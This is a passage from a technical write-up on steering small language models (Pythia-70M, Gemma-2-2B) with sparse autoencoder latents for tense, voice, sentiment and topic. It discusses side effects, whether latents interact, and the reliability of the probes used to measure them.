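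**Voice.** The evidence on voice comes only from probes on Pythia's and Gemma's representations. Neither Jing and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues give an example of steering a model from active to passive text. Testing this would be useful because a passive sentence can have the same content as its active counterpart.

**Sentiment.** Unsteered Pythia-70M continued the prompt "It has been found that" with "the first person to be the one who is the one". With a latent for positive sentiment turned up, it wrote "the most important part of the process" and then began repeating itself. "Important" is at best mildly positive, and the model's writing is too poor to judge whether steering preserved the rest of the meaning.

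The clearest example of steering a text's domain comes from Gemma-2-2B, which was prompted with "Once upon a time,". Without steering, the model wrote about buying a box of pencils when the narrator's children were small. Turning up a science latent changed the topic as intended, and the model wrote about a girl "born with a rare genetic disorder" and then explained congenital heart disease.

Steering also changed the tense, from the past in the unsteered story to the present where the steered one explains that the condition "affects the heart's structure and function". This may not be a fault in the latent, since general statements about science are usually in the present tense and a writer who changed the topic would probably change the tense too.

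When science always appeared with positive sentiment in the SAE's training data, steering with the science latent produced a story about a "brave little girl" with a hole in her heart. "Brave" may reflect the positive sentiment that the SAE had learned along with science. Mueller and colleagues report that steering with such SAEs tended to change several properties at once, although the average selectivity scores do not generally decline, even at a correlation of 0.9.

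On this evidence, neither grammar nor content is consistently easier to steer. Results for tense differ more from one experiment to another than they do from results for topic.

### Latents that do not interact can still have side effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once. If the latents do not interact, the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects. They call this disjointness and distinguish it from independence, which means that steering one property leaves the others unchanged.

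Suppose a tense latent raises a probe's score for "past" by 2 and its score for "positive" by 1, while a sentiment latent raises the score for "positive" by 2 and doesn't change the score for "past".

| Latents steered | Change in "past" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| tense | +2 | +1 |
| sentiment | 0 | +2 |
| both | +2 | +3 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so the latents do not interact. An engineer could therefore predict the result of steering both from the results of steering each. But they could not use the tense latent to change tense alone, because it also makes the text more positive.

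The results matched this pattern. When Mueller and colleagues steered science or positive sentiment together with another property, the sum of the separate effects explained 93 to 100 percent of the variation in the combined effect. This evidence is weaker for the SSAEs because they were trained on the last layer, the same layer the linear probes measure, so the effects should add up almost automatically. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs are a better test because several layers of computation lie between the intervention and the probe.

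Two latents or circuits that occupy separate parts of a representation therefore may not have separate effects on the output. The same is true of the nearly separate directions for grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3.

### How far the results extend

Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B are small models, and it is unclear whether side effects shrink with size. Gemma is about thirty times larger than Pythia, but its latents appeared less independent. The two models also differ in other ways, so this isn't evidence that larger models are harder to steer.

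The generated sentences have exact labels but a narrow vocabulary. The grammar expresses sentiment and domain through phrases such as "the evil sorcerer", which is both negative and fantasy-related, and an SAE could reasonably represent such a phrase with a single latent. Some sentences are also strange, such as "As of today, the discredited theory rejects the inconclusive evidence." The generated sentences can keep science and sentiment uncorrelated, but Pythia and Gemma were trained on ordinary text, where topic, tone and grammatical form are often correlated. Some side effects may therefore reflect what the models learned about English rather than a failure of the SAE.

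The probes may also be unreliable on steered sentences. On unsteered sentences, each probe detected its own property well and scored at chance on the others. But setting a latent to five times its maximum produces representations unlike any in the probes' training data, so the probes may respond to changes that would not appear in the text. Having people label generated text for all four properties would settle whether this happens.

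Steering one latent is also a demanding test when each property depends on about ten latents. A strong push on one latent may disturb the model more than small changes to all ten. Jing and colleagues steered up to four latents in the same layer for simile and politeness, with 200 trials for each setting. The advantage over steering random latents barely grew, so adding latents with the right label is evidently not enough to make steering much more effective.

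A more promising approach is to train for selectivity directly. *RAVEL* (2024) introduces a dataset for testing whether methods can separate concepts that share neurons. It also introduces a method that searches for representations meeting several causal criteria at once, which performed best on the dataset in Llama 2 7B. For tense, the criteria could be that the verbs change from present to past and that probes and human readers detect no change in voice, sentiment or topic.
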